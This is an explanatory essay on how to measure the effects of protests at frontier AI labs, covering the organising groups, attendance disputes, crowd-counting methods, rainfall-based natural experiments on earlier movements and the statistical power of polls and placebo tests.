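# Measuring the effects of protests aimed at frontier AI labs

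## The protests at AI labs and the effects claimed for them

Since 2023, activists have picketed, marched on, blockaded and fasted outside the offices of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI). Most want the companies to pause. They believe that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction, and that competition keeps the labs from slowing down. The protests are small compared with those for other causes. The largest drew a few hundred people, and many drew a few dozen.

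Organisers credit these actions with press coverage, new volunteers and at least one chief executive's public support for a pause. Judging these claims requires a list of protest events, meaning public actions that each have a date, a place, an organiser, a target and a demand. It also requires rough attendance figures, and both the list and the figures are harder to get than one might expect.

### The organisers and their demands

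The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The group took the idea of a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published that March. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, say the group is present in more than 15 countries and has had a total budget of under $600,000 since 2023. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty but asks less of the companies. On the sign-up page for a London march in February 2026, it called on every AI company's chief executive to state support for a pause "in principle", meaning one that all other players would join and independent auditors would monitor. PauseAI keeps its protests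 legal and tells the police about them.

PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Transformer counted it among PauseAI's local groups, but da Rui and Fournes describe it as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. Attributing an American protest to "PauseAI" may therefore credit the wrong organisation.

Stop AI is the most radical of the groups. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 because, according to PauseAI, PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. The Decoder reported from a joint picket at OpenAI in February 2024 that PauseAI could accept artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) if developers made it safe, while the allied group No AGI opposed it outright. Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag and kept that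 position. According to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, protesters at the group's blockade of OpenAI in February 2025 demanded a permanent government ban on AGI and the closure of the company, and police arrested three of them for trespassing. The group professes nonviolence. In November 2025 it denounced a senior member who had allegedly renounced nonviolence and tried to buy weapons, and it warned the AI companies about him.

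Reichstadter began the first of the September 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September, taking water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, as described in The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop at once. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi made a milder demand, that DeepMind halt development if the other companies did too.

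That became the sole demand of Stop the AI Race, the group through which Trazzi organised three San Francisco marches in 2026. According to the group's website, as quoted in Financial Express (2026), each major lab's chief executive must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab credibly does the same. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that, under the proposal, existing systems would stay in use and only the training of larger, more capable ones would stop. Sloan, who joined one of the marches, wrote that he came because it had an objective that a company could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general.

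The demand has changed, however. In March 2026 the marchers called for the conditional pause at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). By 17 September they were asking San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency, and asking lab employees to quit (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*).

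Other groups have protested at the labs over different grievances. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. QuitGPT, which urges people to drop ChatGPT, rallied at OpenAI in early March 2026 in response to the company's contract with the Pentagon, as covered in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit whose founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised the "Freeze AI Now" walkout of 20 October 2026 to press Congress for legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests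 in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. One of the groups there, Ban RSI, wants a global ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays a Guardian report.

Most of these crowds are coalitions. Before the July march, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) gave the number of participating groups as 13. At the QuitGPT rally of about three dozen people, Platformer met protesters who worried about surveillance, data centres' water use, the power of billionaires and human extinction. The demand to record for an event is therefore the one the organiser published beforehand. Otherwise, an analyst may be tempted to look at what a lab later did and find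 a placard that asked for it.

### The main events

Most of the record of the early protests comes from PauseAI itself. PauseAI's list of past protests includes pickets at Google DeepMind on 19 to 22 May 2023, at OpenAI on 20 May and at Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May. Yet PauseAI calls the Brussels protest its first public action in a history of the organisation. The list marks some events as "not officially PauseAI", but not the two earlier pickets. Attendance is just as vague. Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, wrote of a "two-man demo" in King's Cross in 2023, and da Rui and Fournes remember "a handful" of people at PauseAI's first protest.

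By June 2025 the protests had become more specific. PauseAI (2025) accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the external testing and transparency it had promised at the Seoul AI summit the year before. Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that PauseAI members put the company on mock trial outside DeepMind's offices.

The table covers the main actions at the labs' premises. It leaves out protests aimed at governments, such as those PauseAI coordinated in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and violence against individuals, such as the attack on Sam Altman's home.

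| Date | Target and city | Organiser | Demand | Attendance, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Pause | Foot: two at the first King's Cross demonstration that year |
| 20 May 2023 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI | Pause | No figure |
| 12 Feb 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI and No AGI | Pause; no AGI at all | No figure |
| 22 Feb 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | Permanent ban on AGI; close OpenAI | KTVU: three arrests, no crowd figure |
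| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Keep the Seoul testing pledges | Transformer: a few dozen |
| From 1 Sept 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Guido Reichstadter | Stop at once | One hunger striker |
| From 5 or 6 Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Michaël Trazzi, Denys Sheremet | Halt if the others halt | Two hunger strikers |
| 28 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives to back a pause in principle; citizens' assemblies | Transformer: 300 at the peak; Pull the Plug: 500 over the day |
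| 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | QuitGPT | Against the Pentagon contract | Platformer: about three dozen |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Campbell: dozens; Trazzi: nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Hindustan Times: over 200; Financial Express: about 400 |
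| 17 Sept 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | City to declare an AI emergency | Africanews: dozens |
| 20 Oct 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Irreplaceable | Freeze, and federal legislation | KQED: about two dozen |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Two groups, among them Ban RSI | Ban on recursive self-improvement | UA.News: about three dozen |

### Why the attendance figures disagree

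Some of the disagreements over turnout can be resolved. For London, PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers, but a figure of 500 also circulated. According to Transformer, about 300 people attended at the peak, while Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the entire day, including the assembly after the march. Platformer then reported the organisers' figure as "up to 500" for the march, without mentioning that it covered the whole day. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled marching with "thousands" of others, far more than any other account reports.

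The San Francisco figures are harder to reconcile. Campbell wrote of "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march on 21 March began, while Trazzi, the organiser, claimed "nearly 200" for the march as a whole. Late arrivals might account for part of the gap. Two days later, Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) gave Trazzi's figure without attribution, so it is probably not an independent source. The event page of Stop The AI Race (2026) lists 189 people as having gone, which is close to Trazzi's number, but such a page records who signed up rather than who attended.

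Sign-ups can far exceed turnout. PauseAI had 100 people registered for the DeepMind protest of June 2025, and Foot reported that the group expected more than that. Transformer later put the turnout at a few dozen.

Estimates of attendance at the 11 July march range from over 200 to about 400. Hindustan Times attributed the lower figure to the San Francisco Chronicle, and Financial Express gave the higher one without a source. In *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, Hunter (2026), who photographed the march from the street, wrote "hundreds", a description consistent with both figures.

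Even the hunger strikes, which had only three participants, are hard to date exactly. Futurism reported that Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, so he would have finished on 30 September if day one was 1 September. Dazed reported that Trazzi's strike began on 5 September. The San Francisco Standard, describing a Friday visit, wrote that it had begun "six days prior", which suggests the 6th, and reported that Trazzi announced the end on Thursday the 11th after fainting. His strike therefore lasted five to seven days, depending on the source and on whether the first and last days both count. Sheremet was still fasting when the Standard's article appeared. It is safer to record start and end dates, leaving unknown end dates blank, than to copy a reported number of days.

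A workable rule for crowd sizes is to record the lowest and highest figures, never their average. Each figure should be listed with who gave it, whether that person was present, which moment it describes (the start, the peak or the whole day), and whether it repeats someone else's number. Repeated figures count once, and registrations go in a separate column. Verbal estimates need fixed ranges, so that "dozens" always means, say, 24 to 99. The analyst then runs every later calculation twice, once with the low figures and once with the high.

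How much the San Francisco march grew between March and July depends on which published counts one uses. It hardly grew if one takes Trazzi's nearly 200 for March and the Hindustan Times figure for July, but at least quadrupled if one takes Campbell's "dozens" and the Financial Express figure. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said in the London press release that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last", and the growth rate his group reports also depends on which counts it uses.

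### Counting a crowd independently

An independent count needs a counter with no stake in the result and a method that others could repeat. The usual method for a standing crowd goes back to Herbert Jacobs, a Berkeley journalism lecturer who developed it in the 1960s from photographs of student rallies. The counter measures the crowd's area and divides it by an estimate of the space each person takes up. As a rule of thumb, Jacobs allowed about 10 square feet per person in a loose crowd and 4.5 in a dense one. A crowd covering 2,000 square feet would therefore be 200 people if loose and about 440 if dense. A wrong estimate of density could by itself produce the whole spread of figures for 11 July.

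Marches are easier to count because the crowd passes in a line. The counter films from a fixed spot where the route narrows, and two people separately count heads from the recording. One of Hunter's photographs shows the 11 July marchers crossing San Francisco's Fourth Street bridge on their way from OpenAI to Anthropic. Filming with a phone from one end of the bridge would have been enough. A crowd of a few hundred people can be counted this way without estimating.

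A single camera misses those who joined later or left earlier. The remedy is a second counting point and a short survey there. If *A* people pass the first point and *B* pass the second, and a share *p* of those at the second say that they also passed the first, the total is

*N* = *A* + *B*(1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical count of 180 people at the first point and 200 at the second, with *p* at 80 percent, the total is 180 + 40, or 220. This method misses people who pass neither point, so the first camera belongs near the start and the second near the end. Campbell, Financial Express and Trazzi did not say how they got their figures.

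### Four ways a protest might work

Size matters to the organisers because Da Rui and Fournes treat protests as signals of how large and serious their constituency is. They borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that political leaders respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Their main intended audience is legislators. Where the organisers expect a protest to influence the labs, they rely on the press, recruits, executives and employees.

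Press coverage is the route with the most visible results. Organisers of the July march argued that greater public scrutiny could push the companies towards more responsible practices. Da Rui and Fournes say that the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the London march, and that the Wall Street Journal, the Independent and the Guardian used pictures of its pause placards to illustrate articles about public worry over AI. They think each picture ties a general unease to a specific remedy. A researcher can check the coverage in an afternoon, but that would not show whether it changed anyone's opinion, let alone a lab's conduct.

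Protests may also recruit people who go on to do more. Reichstadter intended his fast partly to mobilise others, and on its ninth day Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* credited it with doing so. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi's own strike, according to Dazed, and Trazzi went on to organise the San Francisco marches. This is fairly good evidence for a claim of this kind, since Trazzi publicly tied his action to Reichstadter's. But it concerns only one man, and a former AI researcher with strong views about the risks might have become an activist anyway.

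The demand for a conditional pause is best suited to pressuring executives, because a chief executive can agree to it in a sentence. After Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for such a pause in January 2026, PauseAI declared "one down, two to go" on its sign-up page for London. Stop The AI Race pointed out that this had been the main request of the September 2025 protest at DeepMind. The organisers offer little evidence that the protest influenced him beyond the order of events. As of July, the companies had not directly answered the group's demands, according to Financial Express.

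The appeal to employees is the most direct, and there is the least evidence that it works. Protesters chanted "Quit your job!" outside OpenAI in March 2026 and chalked it on the street, and in September Trazzi invited lab staff to join the march to City Hall. The closest sign of success is that former AI lab employees were in the crowd on 21 March, according to Tech Newsday, but they may well have left their jobs for reasons unrelated to a protest. The people whom Platformer's reporter took for OpenAI employees walked past the chanting and avoided eye contact.

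### Effect, counterfactual and confounder

In each of these cases somebody protested and then something happened. An effect is narrower than that. It is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the protest not taken place:

effect = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

Here *Y*₁ is the outcome with the protest, and *Y*₀, the counterfactual, is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe *Y*₀ because the protest took place, so an analyst has to estimate it.

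The march on 11 July 2026 is an example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that urges Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. An organiser could point out that within three weeks of the march outside their offices, these employees were asking for something close to what the marchers wanted. But if 1,150 of them, to use a made-up number, would have signed anyway, the march added only about 50 signatures. Nobody knows how many would actually have signed without it.

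A confounder is a separate factor that could have caused both the protest and the change credited to it. Axios attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities. Such leaps would lead more people to march on 11 July and more employees to sign the petition at the end of the month, even if no employee had noticed the march.

That July, OpenAI also connected an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to its own internal testing, and the incident appears to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs, as Fortune (2026) reported. The news came out after the march and so cannot have brought anyone to it, which makes the incident strictly a rival cause of the petition rather than a confounder. But comparing employees' views before and after 11 July would still count the incident's influence as part of the march's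 effect.

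## Estimating what would have happened without the protest

The simplest estimate of *Y*₀, the outcome without the protest, is the level of that outcome shortly before it. An analyst polls people in June and again in August, and credits a July march with the difference. If *B* is the level before the march, the difference has two parts:

*Y*₁ − *B* = (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) + (*Y*₀ − *B*)

The difference between measurements taken before and after a march combines the effect of the march with the change that would have happened anyway. An analyst who attributes the whole difference to the march tacitly assumes that the second part is zero.

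A before-and-after comparison is only valid if concern would have stayed the same without the protest. That is rarely true, because people protest when concern is already rising. In an extreme example, Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year of PauseAI's first protests. Someone comparing opinion before and after would attribute all 14 points to a few small protests in London and San Francisco. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a much more likely cause, and it probably helped prompt the protests too. Pew also finds growing worry that AI will take jobs, which is another likely confounder.

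The error can also understate a protest's effect. If organisers call a march at the height of a scare, alarm will tend to subside afterwards with or without the march. A march that slowed the decline would then look like a failure.

Towns with large rallies usually had more sympathisers to begin with, so comparing places instead of dates still does not show what would have happened without the protest. Researchers need something that makes some protests larger than others for reasons unrelated to opinion, such as rain.

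### Rain as a substitute for random assignment

Social scientists call a study that relies on chance variation of this kind a natural experiment. Most natural experiments on protest follow the model of *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013), which examines whether Tea Party rallies helped Republicans in the congressional elections of November 2010. The Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held the rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, the deadline for income tax returns. Estimates of attendance range from 440,000 to 810,000.

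The researchers first split 2,758 counties into the 588 that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day and the 2,170 that got less. Some counties are wetter than others every April, and wet counties may vote differently, so the researchers compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain. Among those counties, whether it rained that day was luck. They also adjusted for population, income, unemployment, ethnic composition and past votes to make the estimates more precise.

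Next, the researchers checked whether the rain was unrelated to politics. Rain in April 2009 could not have affected the November 2008 election, so any difference between rainy and dry counties in 2008 must have come from something other than the rallies. They found no such difference in either party's votes for the House of Representatives, in turnout or in Barack Obama's share of the vote.

Rain roughly halved the crowds at the rallies. It lowered the share of a county's population that attended by 0.082 percentage points, against an average of 0.16 percent. These estimates use the average of attendance figures from the Tea Party itself, the New York Times and a think tank. With the highest of the three figures instead, the reduction was 58 percent.

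In the 2010 election, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties. Democratic votes hardly differed, which suggests that the rallies mobilised supporters more than they converted opponents. Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the number of extra votes per extra protester:

1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The full calculation, which economists call instrumental-variable estimation, gives 12.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 21.

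Twelve votes is a lot for one person to win by attending a rally, and Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by building local groups, whose members then persuaded people they knew. Dry counties had about 13 percent more Tea Party organisers in 2010 and roughly double the turnout at the following year's rallies. In October 2010, a year and a half after the rallies, 12 percent of all survey respondents strongly supported the movement, and the share was nearly 6 points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones.

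House members from dry districts also voted more conservatively in 2010. The American Conservative Union, a lobby group, rates each House member from 0 to 100 by their votes on selected bills. Members from dry districts scored 3.2 to 4.3 points higher, or about one extra conservative vote among the 24 it rated. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the election.

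The estimate of 12.6 votes per protester depends on the assumption that rain affected the election only by keeping people away from the rallies. Rain may also make a rally miserable for those who attend and local newspapers less keen to cover it. Newspapers in rainy areas printed about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20 to 25 percent. If such effects changed votes directly, the estimate attributes too many votes to each protester. The paper acknowledges this possibility. The difference between dry and rainy counties does not depend on the assumption, so the evidence that the rallies mattered is stronger than the evidence for how much each protester contributed.

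### The placebo dates

Another difficulty is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 2,758 counties are not independent observations. Ordinary formulas for statistical error can therefore lead researchers to mistake a regional coincidence for an effect of the protests. Madestam and colleagues allowed for correlation within each state. They then tested their method on placebo dates, which are comparable days without a protest, to see how large a difference arises by chance.

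"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" takes the 627 April days from 1980 to 2008 on which at least a tenth of the counties had significant rain, and tests whether each day's rain predicts what happened in 2009 and 2010. Rain in April 1987 cannot have kept anyone away from a Tea Party rally, so any apparent effect is a coincidence.

| Outcome | Average | Difference between dry and rainy places | Placebo dates with a larger difference, in either direction |
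|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population at the 2009 rallies | 0.16% | 0.082 points | 1.0% |
| Share of population active as organisers, 2010 | 0.058% | 0.0077 points | 4.8% |
| Share of population at the 2010 rallies | 0.070% | 0.065 points | 9.1% |
| Republican share of the vote, 2010 | 52.5% | 1.55 points | 9.1% |
| Conservative voting score in the House, 2010 | 41 | 3.2 to 4.3 points | 9.1% |

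The last column can be read as a p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the protest had no effect. Researchers conventionally require a value below 0.05. All five results meet that threshold under the ordinary formulas, but three do not when compared with the placebo dates. For example, rain on about 57 of the 627 placebo dates predicted the Republican vote share better than rain on the day of the rallies did.

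One defense of the results is to count only the placebo dates on which rain seemed to hurt the Republicans, as the theory predicts, which lowers the figure for vote share to 3.7 percent. Combining the outcomes also strengthens the evidence. When the team averaged them all into one score, 2.9 percent of placebo dates produced a larger effect in either direction, and none produced a larger one in the predicted direction. The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the size of any single effect is much less certain.

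### The Women's March, Earth Day and Black Lives Matter

Larreboure and González used the weather to study the Women's March of January 2017, which drew millions of people across the United States. They found that rain alone did not predict how many people marched in a county, so they used a statistical procedure to select a combination of weather measures that did. They estimated that an extra percentage point of the population marching raised the vote share of women and other under-represented candidates in 2018 by about 13 percentage points. The procedure is legitimate, but searching through many weather measures makes it more likely that some will correlate with turnout by chance.

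Hungerman and Moorthy found that where it had rained on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, people interviewed between 1977 and 1993 were less inclined to support environmental spending. The difference was clear only among those who had been under 20 on Earth Day. Rain that day also predicted more birth defects in the 1980s, presumably because weaker local support for environmental protection left more pollution. The statistical link is strong, and rain on neighbouring days predicted nothing. The evidence for the increase in pollution is weaker, since only one of the five pollutants they examined, carbon monoxide, showed a clear change.

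The study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a placebo test. Klein Teeselink and Melios estimated that an extra percentage point of a county's population protesting raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.3 points. Most of the protests followed the killing of George Floyd on 25 May. When the researchers repeated the analysis for nine other fortnights, rain predicted the election result with a p-value below 0.05 in six of them. The analysis for the fortnight of 29 April, before Floyd was killed, gave almost as large an effect as the analysis for the fortnight of the protests.

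They suggested that wet weather persists, so rain in April is partly a proxy for rain in June. They may be right, but a method that finds effects from protests before they happen cannot show that those protests worked.

### Dickens's pooled estimate

Michael Dickens, a writer who reviewed these natural experiments, excluded the Black Lives Matter study from his main analysis for that reason. That left only the Tea Party and Women's March studies with an estimate of vote share per protester. Combining the two, he found that an extra 1% of the population protesting raises the favoured side's vote share by about 12 percentage points (standard error 4, p-value about 0.003). Including the Black Lives Matter study lowers the estimate to 7.9 points and raises the p-value to 0.044.

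Dickens concluded with 90 percent confidence that protests work in certain contexts, but he was unsure how far the result generalises. In a later discussion he was only about 75 percent confident in the pooled analysis, and said that much of his remaining confidence came from other, weaker evidence. His conclusion concerns peaceful protest, as Wasow's rainfall study found that violent protests in the 1960s lost votes for the protesters' side.

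An estimate pooled from two studies is fragile, so Dickens tested how much unpublished results could change it. Researchers publish striking results more readily than null ones, so for each real study he added an imaginary one that found no effect. The estimate fell from 12 points to 6.4, and the p-value rose to 0.11. The test is harsh, but it shows that two unpublished null results would be enough to make the finding statistically insignificant.

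His pooled estimate for public opinion, which combines support for the Tea Party with support for environmental spending, is weaker still. It is 2.7 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is compatible with no effect. Opinion matters more than votes for assessing the AI protests, because the question of pausing AI development has not yet decided an election.

Dickens also didn't register his methods in advance, and he changed several of them as he worked. He discloses that he donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would have preferred to find that protests work. But he published his code and a list of the changes, so others can check whether his choices affected the results.

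Some organisers would object to these estimates because a protest may have effects that don't appear in a vote count. It may make people willing to discuss a demand they once thought eccentric, or give scattered sympathisers a reason to meet. This is a fair complaint about what the studies measure, but it isn't evidence that those effects occurred.

### Fourteen movements, one shift in opinion

Natural experiments exist for only a few famous protests. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) tried to avoid selecting only successful protests by starting from a database of 110,000 American protest events between January 2017 and May 2022. They looked for sudden surges in protest on a topic and found 14 movements they could match with survey data. These ranged from the first Women's March, with over 4 million participants, to two waves that each drew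 fewer than 30,000. The topics included guns, immigration, climate, race and a possible war with Iran.

For each movement, the researchers collected tweets and Google searches on the protesters' issue. They tracked opinion with three surveys, the largest of which interviewed about 1,000 adults every day from July 2019 to January 2021. With daily interviews, they could see whether opinion was already changing before a protest, which they could not have learned from one poll before it and one after.

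They then looked for a jump in each series when a movement began. Since the event that triggered the protests could also cause such a jump, they repeated the analysis for six movements that no particular event had set off. They also used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in counties with less protest from the change in counties with more.

Protests got people's attention. Tweets and searches about the protesters' issue rose sharply for most of the movements, then fell back to their earlier level within two weeks. More Americans also named the issue among the country's most important problems, but that increase nearly disappeared in the movements without a triggering event and in the comparison between counties, so the triggering events probably caused most of it.

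On policy views, only the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 stood out. Gethin and Pons describe a large and sustained rise in liberal answers to questions about race, and lower support for Donald Trump, though these effects did not hold in every variation of their analysis. For most of the other movements and questions, they estimate effects close to zero, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out large effects.

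Researchers disagree about whether the protests caused the shift on race. Reny and Newman, whose study Gethin and Pons cite, also found that racial attitudes became more liberal after Floyd's death, but no more so in areas with more protests. We would expect this result if people were reacting to the killing and the news of it, but also if the protests changed minds nationally through television.

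Gethin and Pons suggest that exceptional media coverage may explain why this movement differed from the others. Size does not explain the difference, because the 2017 and 2018 Women's Marches and the 2018 March for Our Lives, which called for gun control, were larger and did not consistently move opinion.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Tea Party estimate of 12 votes per protester, though the studies measure different things. The Tea Party estimate covers votes cast a year and a half after the rallies, in places where the rallies had produced lasting local groups. Surveys taken in the weeks around a protest could miss such slow effects. Gethin and Pons also consider the Earth Day study compatible with their own, because a poll of adults in the summer of 1970 would have shown little change if only people who were young at the time changed their views.

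The 14 movements are a better guide to an ordinary protest than the rainfall papers are. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) note in *Protests*, their survey of the field, that researchers disproportionately study large, successful protests and understudy the smaller, less successful majority. Someone who read only the rainfall papers would therefore expect too large an effect from a typical march.

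### From 542 counties to three offices

The main obstacle to studying the AI protests in the same way is the lack of separate rallies with different weather. Hundreds of Tea Party rallies took place on one day, some in the rain and some not. The San Francisco marchers of 11 July 2026 walked between three offices in a single city, so rain would have thinned the crowd at all three, and San Francisco hardly ever has rain in July. Crowd size is a smaller obstacle. A Tea Party rally drew 815 people on average, two to four times the 200 to 400 that news outlets reported for the San Francisco march.

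Pooling several years of protests does not help much. The 14 main actions at the labs' premises between May 2023 and November 2026 had different organisers, demands and forms. Light rain does not affect a hunger striker in a doorway the same way it affects a march of 200 people. Even if it did, 14 observations would be far too few, since the method gave uncertain answers with 2,758.

Labs also differ from politicians as targets of protest. A member of Congress who ignores a large crowd may lose the next election, and the Tea Party study traces the effect of rallies on votes and then on conduct in office. The figure of 12.6 votes per protester has no equivalent for a lab such as Anthropic, which depends on its staff, customers, investors and regulators rather than on voters. The rally studies do not examine how any of these groups respond to a march.

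To obtain a conditional pause, protesters need to persuade a handful of executives rather than millions of voters. A small crowd might be enough if the right people notice it, but executives might equally be able to ignore it without consequence.

Location also limits how far these findings apply. All the natural experiments and all 14 movements are American, but several of the protests at Google DeepMind took place in London. Cantoni and colleagues list the United States among the most studied countries relative to how often protests occur there, and the United Kingdom among the least studied.

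### The smallest shift a poll can detect

An assessor could still poll the public before and after a march. Whether that is worth the money depends on the smallest true change that the two polls would be likely to detect. For two independent random samples of *n* people each, that change is

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of people who hold the view at the start. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80 percent power, so it would detect a true change of size *d* four times out of five.

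Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,488 adults in June 2026. With *p* at 50 percent, two samples of that size can detect a change of about 3.4 points, and two samples of 2,000 can detect about 4.4. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many respondents.

These figures are optimistic because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds error. Pew Research Center gives a margin of 1.8 points for its June survey, compared with about 1.7 for a simple random sample of the same size. Using the published margin raises the detectable change from 3.4 points to about 3.6.

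The effect of a march is likely to be far smaller than that. Suppose the 11 July march drew 400 people and each changed 12.6 minds, a generous assumption based on the Tea Party study. That makes about 5,000 people, or 0.002 percent of some 265 million American adults. To detect such a change, each poll would need about 11 billion respondents, more than the world's population. If all 5,000 lived in San Francisco, opinion among the city's adults would shift by roughly 0.7 percentage points, and each poll would need to survey some 75,000 of them.

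Re-interviewing the same people makes it possible to detect smaller changes. If their answers in the two rounds correlate at *r*, the smallest detectable change is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible for a settled opinion, a survey of 3,488 people could detect a change of 1.8 points. That is still not nearly sensitive enough to measure the effect of one march.

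Polls are better suited to detecting whether all the protests together have coincided with a large shift in opinion, and Pew Research Center's polls show no such shift. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52 percent in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. Every sizeable march on the labs up to June 2026 took place during this period, but no change in the series reached 3.4 points, the smallest that two samples of the latest size could reliably detect.

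Even with a flat line, the protests may have moved opinion by a point, or kept concern from falling as people got used to AI. The question is about AI in daily life, and someone could welcome a chatbot at work but still want the labs to stop training larger models.

The national average may also hide changes within groups. Concern has kept climbing among the young, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb, while their excitement has dropped off*. The protests could explain this, since many protesters address young people, but worry about jobs is an obvious rival explanation. Changes within subgroups are also harder to detect. With 500 young respondents in each poll, the smallest detectable change is almost 9 points.

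### What works with a handful of protests

Placebo dates are still useful when there is only one protest, if the outcome is measured often enough. Annual polls are too infrequent, but daily search volumes might work. Online interest faded within two weeks in the study by Gethin and Pons, so the analyst should look at days and weeks rather than months.

The analyst measures the change around the protest, say in searches for "pause AI" between the week before and the week after. Then they measure the same change around *m* comparable dates without a protest. If *b* of those dates show a change at least as large,

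*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

With one protest day and 19 comparable placebo dates (*m* = 19), the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, however large the change. Getting below 0.05 requires at least 20 placebo dates, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99.

Finding that many comparable days is hard. The march of 11 July 2026 fell on a Saturday, so the natural placebo dates are other Saturdays. But the previous 20 include 28 February and 21 March, when protesters marched on labs in London and San Francisco. Leaving those two out means going back to 7 February, and AI news in February may be very different from AI news in July. Neighbouring Saturdays also share a week of data, so 20 of them give less information than 20 independent tests.

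The reason for the protest also affects which days it can be compared with, because the event that prompted it can itself change the outcome. QuitGPT rallied outside OpenAI in March 2026 because of the company's contract with the Pentagon, so ordinary days are a poor guide to what would have happened during that controversy without the rally. They are a better comparison for a march whose date the organisers fixed weeks earlier. Gethin and Pons singled out movements without a trigger for the same reason.

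Analyzing several protests together can give a stronger result than analyzing any one alone. For example, if each of Stop the AI Race's three San Francisco marches of 2026 has nine placebo dates of its own, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to choose one day from each march's set of ten. The analyst adds up the changes for each combination and ranks the total for the three real marches among them. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a single march.

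A comparison series helps to remove the influence of other news. The analyst picks a series that the same news would affect but the protest would not, and subtracts its change:

effect = (change in the affected series) − (change in the comparison series)

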